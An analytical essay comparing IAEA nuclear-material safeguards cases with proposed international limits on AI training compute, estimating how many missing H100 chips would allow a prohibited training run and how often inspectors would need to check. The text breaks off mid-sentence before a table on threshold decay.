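On 14 March 2023, IAEA inspectors visited a storage site in southern Libya that the government did not control and found that ten drums holding about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium, a quarter of an SQ, were missing. The drums held about 18 kilograms of uranium-235, too little for one SQ of high-enriched uranium even with perfect enrichment.

The material was ore concentrate, which comes too early in the fuel cycle for full accounting to apply. According to the IAEA glossary, the complete procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Before that point, a state mainly has to report what it has and what it ships. The drums were still discrete items, so an inspector could see without statistics that some were missing. Within two days, the armed force that controlled the area said it had found them about five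 kilometres from the store, and the IAEA soon confirmed that most of the uranium was there. Nobody suggested that the Libyan state had diverted it, and the Board made no finding.

Iran's discrepancies were nominally smaller but lasted much longer. In 2011, inspectors at a Tehran laboratory measured natural uranium metal and waste left over from conversion experiments between 1995 and 2002, and found 19.8 kilograms less than the operator had declared, or 0.2% of an SQ. Kuperman and colleagues use the case to show that suspicion of diversion in Iran was more than hypothetical. The IAEA reported in August 2012 that further analysis and explanations from Iran had reduced the discrepancy, but it had not fully resolved the matter by early 2013.

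Inspectors would not normally spend long on 20 kilograms of natural uranium. This batch mattered because it was metal, which weapon-makers need and civilian power reactors seldom use, and because the IAEA was already investigating whether Iran had worked on weapons. A missing kilogram could be a measurement error, or Iran could have used it in an undeclared experiment.

From 2019, IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places where Iran had declared no nuclear activity. A swab from a wall cannot show whether a building once held a gram or a tonne. In May 2025 the director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of its work had used undeclared material. On 12 June the Board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate on these questions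 since 2019 constituted non-compliance.

The finding rested on this old material of unknown amount, not on Iran's declared stock of 60% uranium.

### Paragraph 19

The Board's 2025 resolution also drew on paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the model agreement. That paragraph applies when the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material that should be under safeguards. The Board may then report the state to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It may also take the other measures in Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, which include cutting off assistance. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

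This test depends on whether inspectors can rule out diversion. Nobody has to prove that material was diverted, or even that a particular kilogram is missing. A few grams with a false history may be enough to prevent inspectors from ruling it out, while 70 kilograms in a known set of cabinets may not. The test sets no minimum amount, and neither does the IAEA glossary's definition of non-compliance.

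The SQ, the one figure in the system, belongs to paragraph 28 of the agreement, which sets out what inspectors should look for. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, distinguish this technical objective from the agreement's purpose, which is in its second paragraph. On their account, the whole system assumes that a state breaking its obligations will leave indications that inspectors can detect. A discrepancy is one such indication. The 2022 glossary's definition of an anomaly gives no amount.

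If they are right, the Board's remark that South Korea's quantities "have not been significant" is a poor reason to think that South Korea had kept its agreement, though it would be a good reason to think that inspectors had not failed badly by missing the experiments. Paragraph 19 still lets the Board consider size in a narrower way, since the Board may feel more assured about a state whose undeclared work involved less than a gram of material.

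### Should the Board have a choice?

The two texts differ on whether the Board must report non-compliance. Paragraph 19 says that the Board "may" report a state. Article XII.C says that inspectors shall report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report on to the Board, and that the Board "shall" report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council. On a strict reading, the Board has to determine whether non-compliance occurred and, if it did, report it. In practice, the Board has treated the finding itself as a decision, and governments negotiate over it.

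Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, including when the South Korean case arose, has argued for the strict reading. He thinks the Board set a bad precedent, for political reasons, by being lenient towards South Korea and, a few months later, towards Egypt over undeclared experiments. A state accused later can cite these cases to argue that the rules depend on a state's allies. North Korea made the same complaint about the rules in 1994. Goldschmidt thinks the Board should have found non-compliance and informed the Security Council without asking it to act.

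In 1992 the IAEA Board reported Romania to the Security Council over a laboratory quantity of plutonium that scientists had separated under the Ceaușescu government. The new government had itself asked for an inspection. In 2004 the Board also reported Libya, which had just given up a secret weapons programme, and praised its cooperation in the same resolution. Neither state suffered for being reported. Romania's case is hard to reconcile with South Korea's. Both involved a tiny amount of plutonium and a government that came forward, but the Board found only Romania in non-compliance.

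John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office for two decades, has defended a larger role for judgement. Safeguards agreements impose many duties, including deadlines for routine reports, and states regularly fail to meet some of them. If every lapse went to the Security Council, the serious ones would be harder to pick out, and governments would have a reason not to admit to old experiments. In his view, the Board should therefore consider how serious a breach is, whether the state intended or concealed it, and how the state behaved afterwards.

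This is persuasive about late paperwork but less so about South Korea, where the breaches were not clerical and some had gone undeclared for over twenty years. Carlson's questions, applied honestly, would probably have led to a finding there. Goldschmidt's approach has a weakness too, because an automatic rule only shifts the discretion to the IAEA's staff. They can write of "failures" or "breaches" and avoid the word that triggers the procedure, as they did in the 2003 reports on Iran, and they depend on the same governments for money and access.

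It seems better for the Board to decide whether a state has broken its agreement regardless of the amount of material involved, and then to use its judgement on how to respond. Romania and Libya show that it can do this. Routine lapses would simply be corrected. The drawback is that "non-compliance" would become a milder word, and governments that want it to carry a threat may not accept that.

### The cases compared

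The cases below are limited to those that became known through announcements, leaks or public disputes, because the IAEA keeps most of its findings about individual plants confidential. The agency does not treat a missed inspection goal as evidence of diversion. Its staff look for the cause and ask the state to correct it, according to FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017). In 2000 the IAEA fully met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with direct-use material and partly met it at 7%, which leaves about 14 where it missed the goal. It explained the failures without naming the plants or countries, and its report for 2015 gave no such figures.

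The cases run from the largest known amount to the smallest, followed by the one whose amount was not measured. All the findings of non-compliance are in the lower half, and in each of them inspectors were worried about more than the known amount.

| Case | Amount | Size in SQ | How it came to light | Explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai reprocessing plant, 2003 | 206 kg of plutonium, revised to 59 kg | 26, revised to 7.4 | Comparison of reactor calculations with plant measurements; IAEA waste samples | Plutonium in waste and on metal tubes, decay, calculation error | IAEA accepted the revision; no finding |
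| Tokai fuel plant, 1994 | About 70 kg of plutonium | 9 | Operator's measurements, publicised by a campaign group | Dust in glove boxes | $100 million clean-out; under 10 kg left in 1996; no finding |
| Libya, 2023 | 2.5 t of natural uranium | 0.25 | Inspectors found drums gone | Removed from a store outside government control | Most recovered within days; no finding |
| South Korea, 2004 | 154 kg of natural uranium metal; 0.7 g of plutonium; 0.2 g of enriched uranium | 0.015 for the metal; under 0.0001 for the plutonium | State's declaration, after IAEA questions | Scientists acting without permission, according to the government | "Serious concern"; no finding |
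| North Korea, 1992–93 | 90 g of plutonium declared; true amount unknown | 0.01 declared; possibly 1 or more | Chemical analysis of samples | A single experiment, which the samples contradicted | Non-compliance; reported to Security Council |
| Iran, Tehran laboratory, 2011 | 19.8 kg of natural uranium | 0.002 | Physical stocktaking | Iran's clarifications accounted for part | Reduced in 2012; still open in early 2013 |
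| Iran, undeclared sites, 2019–25 | Unknown | Unknown | Particles in environmental samples | None that the IAEA found credible | Non-compliance, June 2025 |

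## How many missing AI chips would allow a prohibited training run

Missing plutonium can be measured in significant quantities (SQs) of 8 kilograms each, but no such unit exists yet for AI chips. The equivalent would be a chip threshold, the number of missing H100-equivalents that would be enough for a prohibited training run within a stated time. Once a treaty sets the largest permitted run, the threshold is easy to calculate, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

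### The formula

*N* = *C* ÷ (*P* × *u* × *T*)

*N* is the number of chips, and *C* is the limit on a training run's compute in FLOP. *P* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *T* is the running time in seconds. Utilization, *u*, is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves.

At 40% utilization, an H100 performs 0.4 × 989 × 10¹², or about 3.96 × 10¹⁴, useful operations a second, which comes to 3.08 × 10²¹ over 90 days (7.776 million seconds). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time therefore needs 10²⁴ ÷ (3.08 × 10²¹), or about 325 chips. Other limits scale in proportion:

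| Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for one year | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 80 | 29,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 800 | 290,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 8,000 | 2.9 million |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 80,000 | 29 million |

A chip-day here is one H100 running for a day at 40% utilization, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 40 chips missing from the data centre in the earlier example could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, or one of 10²⁷ FLOP in two thousand years.

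### Utilization and precision

Utilization depends on how well engineers keep thousands of chips supplied with data, and outsiders can only estimate it. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had assumed 60–70% utilization in his estimates for Anthropic's models. He lowered this to perhaps 40% after the company disclosed new information about its training runs (reply to backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

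Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. An H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer who can train a model with shorter numbers needs half as many chips for the same count of operations. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, the two assumptions together change the answer by a factor of six:

| Utilization | Chips needed, 16-bit | Chips needed, 8-bit |
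|---|---|---|
| 20% | 650 | 325 |
| 30% | 433 | 217 |
| 40% | 325 | 163 |
| 50% | 260 | 130 |
| 60% | 217 | 108 |

The 8-bit column holds only if the treaty counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. If the treaty counted it as half, the developer would have to perform twice as many operations to reach the limit, and the saving in chips would disappear. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a full operation, because it uses either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

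The IAEA sets its thresholds for a technically capable state. A treaty body following the same principle would assume something like 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which gives 130 chips. The 325 in the first table is a mid-range estimate, and a state with good engineers could complete the run with fewer.

The H100-equivalent is also a less reliable measure for newer chips. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If inspectors rate Rubin chips by their 16-bit speed, 74 H100-equivalents of them could do in 8-bit what takes 325 H100-equivalents in 16-bit. Scher and colleagues also give an alternative definition of the H100-equivalent, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. If inspectors applied this definition at 8 bits, the same Rubin chips would count as about 163 H100-equivalents, which is also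 about how many H100s would be needed to do the same work in 8-bit.

### The limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four published proposals for how large a training run a treaty should forbid. The highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ as a figure that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny, though Koopmanschap and Barten list the paper as proposing a ban at that level. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, put the ban at 10²⁷.

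Some of the proposals also limit speed, in FLOP per second. These limits can be converted into a number of chips without assumptions about time or utilization. A limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second equals about 10,100 H100s, at 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second each.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Chips for such a run in 90 days | Ban above this speed | Oversight above this speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
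| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 325 | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3,250 | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,100 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (101 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,010 H100s) |

Aguirre's upper speed limit differs from the others because it restricts how fast an AI model may produce outputs. It would therefore apply to the chips running one model, not to everything in a building.

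Miotti and colleagues' two bans imply very different chip thresholds. If the speed limit applies to each facility, the largest legal facility would need almost eight years at 40% utilization to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A state with 20,000 missing chips would have a sixteenth of what it needs to reach the limit on training runs in 90 days, but enough for a facility twice the size the speed limit permits. An inspectorate would do better to work from the lower threshold, since a state would have to assemble the chips before it could finish the run.

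The proposals differ mainly in whether they would halt AI at its present level or take it back to an earlier one. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any of those. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the models of August 2025, citing DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They left this margin because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires. Their limit is still no lower than the global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that *Taking control* (2023) recommended and described as about the size of ChatGPT.

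Anthropic has lowered the training compute threshold it recommends, though this threshold is for regulation, not a ban. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), it earlier called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish said that the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

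A treaty could instead set its goal as a share of the world's chips. The "Plan A" of the AI 2040 project seeks declarations covering about 99% of global AI computing capacity, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the undeclared 1% would be about 202,000 chips. If the average chip is as fast as an H100, these could perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for about 600 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A chip threshold should therefore be an absolute quantity, as the SQ is.

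### The 16-chip line

The same draft treaty contains the closest thing to an SQ for chips. Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Each country would have to put all such clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor their use, but smaller sets could stay where they are.

They checked the number against their limits on training, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic:

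Speed of 16 chips = 16 × (2 × 989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Time to 10²² FLOP = 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Time to 10²⁴ FLOP ≈ 731 days ≈ 2 years

Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could reach the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues consider a two-year run "somewhat impractical". Under the first table's assumptions of 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, reaching the upper limit would take five years.

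Their other reasons are mostly practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the threshold by accident with a few old game consoles. They also think training on this scale probably poses little risk, provided the treaty restricts research into better algorithms. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find, but they acknowledge it might have to drop to 8 H100s.

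This is a sensible way to choose a rule, but the number 16, like the SQ, mixes the amount that is dangerous with the amount inspectors can manage.

The draft also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues do not calculate how long 16 chips would take to reach it, but on their assumptions it would take 73 days. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break this limit repeatedly. To extend the time to a year, the monitoring threshold would have to drop to three chips, which would cover many small owners.

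The line also applies to each cluster separately. Two clusters of 16 chips, working together without losing efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and nine would reach it in under 90 days. The draft forbids countries from splitting up or rotating chips to stay below the line, but inspectors would have to detect this.

Someone could instead object that 16 is far too low. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would take about 200 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and companies have trained models at roughly that scale without causing a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could lead to human extinction. Readers who think that risk is much lower will want a higher limit.

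Under the draft, a country must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, so removing even one chip from a declared data centre without notice would be a breach. The number 16 therefore does not mean that the data centre may lose 15 chips.

### Which activity should set the number

So far the calculation has mostly assumed that a state wants to train a new model from scratch. Most of that work is pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text or other data. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of all training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also improve models considerably through later stages, such as training a model to reason through problems, and by having one model produce training data for another.

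A state could skip pretraining and use the missing chips to train an existing model further. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Their limit for further training is therefore ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, reaching that limit takes about 33 chips for 90 days, or 8 for a year. The IAEA likewise sets a lower SQ for high-enriched uranium than for low-enriched uranium, because more of the enrichment is already done.

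The number also depends on which operations count towards the limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU's law counts all computation meant to improve the model before its release, including producing synthetic data. Aguirre would also count the computation behind any earlier model whose output went into the new one.

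A cumulative count closes loopholes, but it lowers the chip threshold. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in total and a state has legally trained a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP under supervision. Another 10²³ FLOP would bring the model to the limit, which would take 33 hidden chips 90 days, whereas training from scratch in that time would take 325 chips. An inspectorate would therefore have to know how much training compute a state's legal models had already used before it could tell how many missing chips mattered.

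Running a finished model is harder to fit into the formula, because there is no total number of FLOP at which it becomes dangerous. More computation does let a model do more, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated cyberattack that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model could finish it without a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

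By a rough calculation, this takes few chips. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter (internal number) it uses, so one that uses 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP per token. A hacking attempt of 30 million tokens would take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a little less than one chip-day. The 325 chips that could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days could instead make about 370 such attempts every day. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, but at 10% utilization they could still make about 90 attempts a day.

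Scher and colleagues built their treaty around training partly because, as of August 2025, they did not think that just running existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. That assumption had become less plausible by December 2026, when McCandlish said that AI was taking on more of the research into algorithms and that this could speed up progress even without much larger training runs.

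Human researchers could use missing chips for the same purpose. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much computing capacity developers had needed to invent new training methods. If the trends it found continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. The median total computation, excluding innovations that need hardly any, will be about 10²⁴ FLOP.

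If a treaty limits several activities, its chip threshold should be based on the activity that needs the fewest chips, since a state with hidden chips can choose how to use them. Under Scher and colleagues' limits, that activity is further training, which gives a threshold of about 33 chips, or 13 on their more demanding assumptions. To set a threshold for running finished models, governments would have to decide how many unsupervised copies of which model they would accept.

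### Failed runs and pooled clusters

The chip formula can include an allowance for losses, as the SQ does. If a share *l* of the computation goes to waste, the state needs

*N* = *C* ÷ [*P* × *u* × *T* × (1 − *l*)]

If a quarter of the work is lost, the training run needs 433 chips instead of 325. Allowing for this means more chips could go missing before anyone treated the loss as serious.

There are good reasons to keep the allowance for crashes and experiments small. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a crash usually loses only the work since the last copy. The utilization figure may already include part of that loss, in which case a further allowance would count it twice. The draft by Scher and colleagues also leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored, so a state could do much of its experimenting in the open and need the hidden chips only for the final run.

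A state might instead spread its chips over many small sites and pool them by linking the sites. If linking caused no loss of efficiency, 21 clusters of 16 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. If distance halved their efficiency, the run would need 41 clusters.

It is uncertain how much efficiency a state would lose. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that delays and lack of memory make pooled small chips far less useful than their raw speed suggests, and puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1% of the scale of frontier models. If a frontier model takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, that run took about 10²³, which is a tenth of the draft treaty's limit for new models but equal to its limit for further training. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 DeepMind research in which models were trained across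 separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, with comparable results. A government with its own fibre-optic lines would also find decentralized training easier than volunteers on home internet connections would.

Rules that apply only to single buildings are therefore easy to get around. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting from data centres with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 101,000 H100s. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warned that developers might train frontier models across several smaller sites, none of which reached that threshold. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they work together or if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, and restricting research into distributed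 training.

The safest assumption is that a state can pool all its missing chips. The inspectorate would then add up the losses across the country and compare the total with the threshold, much as the IAEA now plans its inspections for each state as a whole.

### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

A threshold for missing chips has to specify a length of time, because chips do more computation the longer they run, while a quantity of plutonium stays the same. For example, 325 chips running for 90 days do about as much computation as 80 chips running for a year. The chip-day is therefore a better counterpart to the kilogram, and under the first table's assumptions a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A missing chip supplies another chip-day every day until it wears out or someone finds it. The state still has its chips after a training run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium,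 so with 325 chips it could complete four runs of this size a year.

Chips also have many more lawful uses than plutonium, which is alarming when it goes missing because it has few private uses. Most AI chips are not training frontier models, and the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A smuggler might have resold a missing chip to someone in another country who uses it to run an ordinary chatbot. Finding 325 chips missing is therefore weaker evidence of a state's intentions than finding 8 kilograms of plutonium missing, even if each amount is enough for its prohibited use.

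The link between amount and danger is also much weaker for chips than for nuclear material. Cochran and Paine's figure for plutonium differed from the IAEA's by a factor of eight, but both sides agreed on what a nuclear explosion was. The four proposals differ by a factor of a thousand on the size of a dangerous training run, and none can cite a run that caused the harm it is meant to prevent. Capabilities can also appear suddenly as models grow. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored, but a treaty body would find it just as hard to predict what the next size of model could do.

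Anthropic's disclosure has made the link look even weaker. The forum user who started the discussion called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because hidden clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Nesov, who joined the discussion, was less worried. He noted that the disclosure covered only most of Anthropic's models, and guessed that the strongest might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²⁶ with the training methods discovered since. Even the lower figure would require a state to run 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization, a hundred times the threshold that follows from a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If he is right, that limit leaves a wide margin for now, but he is guessing at figures that Anthropic keeps secret.

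### The case for counting compute anyway

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. They settle for compute as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives further reasons to use compute. It argues that training requires compute, that a developer can estimate the amount beforehand and a regulator can check it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares small companies and university researchers, who could not afford to reach it.

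There is some evidence that the proxy tracks capability over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that training compute and the length of task that AI systems can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In its model, slower growth in compute leads to slower growth in task length. However, many other things also grew steadily in those years, and the model assumes that software cannot improve rapidly on its own. If it could, that would weaken the proxy most.

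The alternatives also have problems. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot detect a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but listed several drawbacks, including that pretraining loss does not account for the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

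Both alternatives also require access to the model. An inspector whose count is 325 chips short has no model to test, and may not know whether one exists. The inspector can still use the formula, because they know roughly how fast the chips are and how long they have been missing, and have to guess only the utilization.

The law journal article, however, recommends a compute threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, which is less than the treaty proposals call for. A chip threshold used to decide when inspectors should investigate fits that recommendation well. A ban on every run above 10²⁴ FLOP needs a stronger justification, because it will forbid some harmless models and may permit some harmful ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest combining a compute limit with performance tests. Regulators would keep the limit in FLOP, test new models on a broad range of tasks, and lower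 the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before.

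## How soon missing chips must be noticed, and how often the number must change

A state that takes 3,250 H100s from a declared data centre has to move, install, connect and test them before it can begin a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which then takes 90 days. The setup time plus those 90 days is the chip counterpart of the IAEA's conversion time, and it limits how long a loss can safely go unnoticed.

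### From missing chips to a finished model

xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, is a well-documented example of a fast build. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said the project took 122 days and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI says it doubled the cluster in another 92 days. Preparing the site evidently took much longer than getting the first chips to work, and a state could prepare a site before it took any chips.

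If the state has prepared everything it can in advance, as the IAEA assumes for its conversion times, only the steps that need the chips themselves remain:

| Step | What a state can do beforehand | Days once the chips are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Everything | 0 |
| Cables, switches and storage | Nearly everything | 0 |
| Training code and data | Everything | 0 |
| Transport | Plan the route | 3 |
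| Installation and connection | Rehearse | 5 |
| Testing and repairs | Stock spare parts | 2 |
| Training | Nothing | Depends on the number of chips |

The ten days for transport, installation and testing are an assumption. xAI took about twice as long at Memphis, for a cluster thirty times as large. Rehearsal would be easy because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves small training runs unmonitored.

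The last row has no equivalent in the nuclear table. Plutonium's conversion time depends on its form, so the IAEA could set one deadline for metal and another for spent fuel, whereas the conversion time for chips depends mainly on how many are missing.

### The chip-day budget

It is therefore easier to start from the total amount of work, which for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization is about 293,000 chip-days. A state can spend this budget slowly with a few chips or quickly with many. Suppose that it needs ten days to set up and that other governments need 14 days to respond once they learn of the loss. Subtracting the response time from the conversion time gives the latest day on which inspectors can usefully notice:

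| Missing chips | Training (days) | Conversion time (days) | Latest useful notice (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 293 | 303 | 289 |
| 3,250 | 90 | 100 | 86 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 39 | 25 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 13 | Already too late |

The times for the largest clusters are probably somewhat too short, because training steps must run one after another and a huge cluster may use its chips less efficiently on a brief run.

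No single deadline suits all these cases. If inspectors counted every 90 days, a state that removed 30,000 chips just after a count could finish its run on day 20 and complete seven more before the next count. A full count every six days would catch that theft in time, but inspectors would have to do about 60 a year, when catching a loss of 3,250 chips in time takes only four or five.

A better schedule checks for larger losses more often. Inspectors could do a full count by serial number about every 12 weeks, a partial check able to reveal 10,000 missing chips every three weeks, and a quick check for 30,000 missing chips every five days. The frequent checks can be cruder, since removing 30,000 chips would leave hundreds of empty racks and noticeably reduce electricity use. No interval between checks is short enough for a loss of 100,000 chips if the response takes two weeks. Governments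 would have to agree on a faster response or make such a removal physically difficult.

A budget in chip-days also catches a slow theft that a threshold in chips would miss. Suppose a state removes 500 chips at the start of each month and puts them to work at once. At the end of the sixth month 3,000 chips are missing, which is below the threshold of 3,250, but they have done 500 × 30 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 315,000 chip-days of work, which exceeds the budget. An inspectorate could keep a running total by adding up the days since each missing chip was last verified. A thousand chips last verified 60 days ago would add 60,000 chip-days, a fifth of the budget.

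Finding the chips would stop the total from rising but should not reset it to zero. A state that returns chips after a training run keeps the model, whereas a state that returns stolen plutonium can no longer make a bomb with it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte and that nobody has worked out how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Late detection is therefore harder to remedy for chips than for plutonium.

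### Ninety days and fourteen days

Besides the 14-day notice of transfers, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require each country to update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days.

The draft's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, with a budget of only 29,000 chip-days. With the assumptions above, a check every 90 days would give timely warning of a loss of up to about 310 chips. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure would be about 3,100. A state with 3,250 missing chips could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run 19 days after taking them.

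This flaw is smaller than it seems, because the register is only the book inventory. The draft also provides for continuous on-site verification at declared clusters, where inspectors might notice a large removal within hours. A country that wanted to cheat could file a false register on time anyway. The 90-day update is most useful as a date when the records must match the physical count.

The 14-day notice has a different use: if every honest movement is announced, a lorry leaving with chips and no notice is immediately suspicious. Inspectors may also watch announced transfers, when the chips would otherwise be out of sight. An exception for emergencies weakens the rule by letting a country move chips first and report "as soon as practicable". With 30,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes one day, so the exception needs a reporting deadline set in hours.

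Scher and colleagues suggest treating larger amounts more urgently when the treaty begins. Their draft gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate their clusters, but it could instead require them to declare data centres with over 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with over 10,000 in the next 30. They worry that staged deadlines would give states more time to hide chips. This is a real drawback at the start of a treaty, but not in routine inspections, where the chips are already registered.

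### Why the threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, but all these figures assume that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP stays equally dangerous. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a chip threshold that starts at *N* should fall to *N* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold fall per year, based on historical trends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

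*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which the training method stayed the same while the size changed. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

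Because *k* is in the exponent, a small change in it makes a large difference. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall, Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold. Older work found slower progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, showed that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Starting from 3,250 chips, the estimates lead to very different thresholds:

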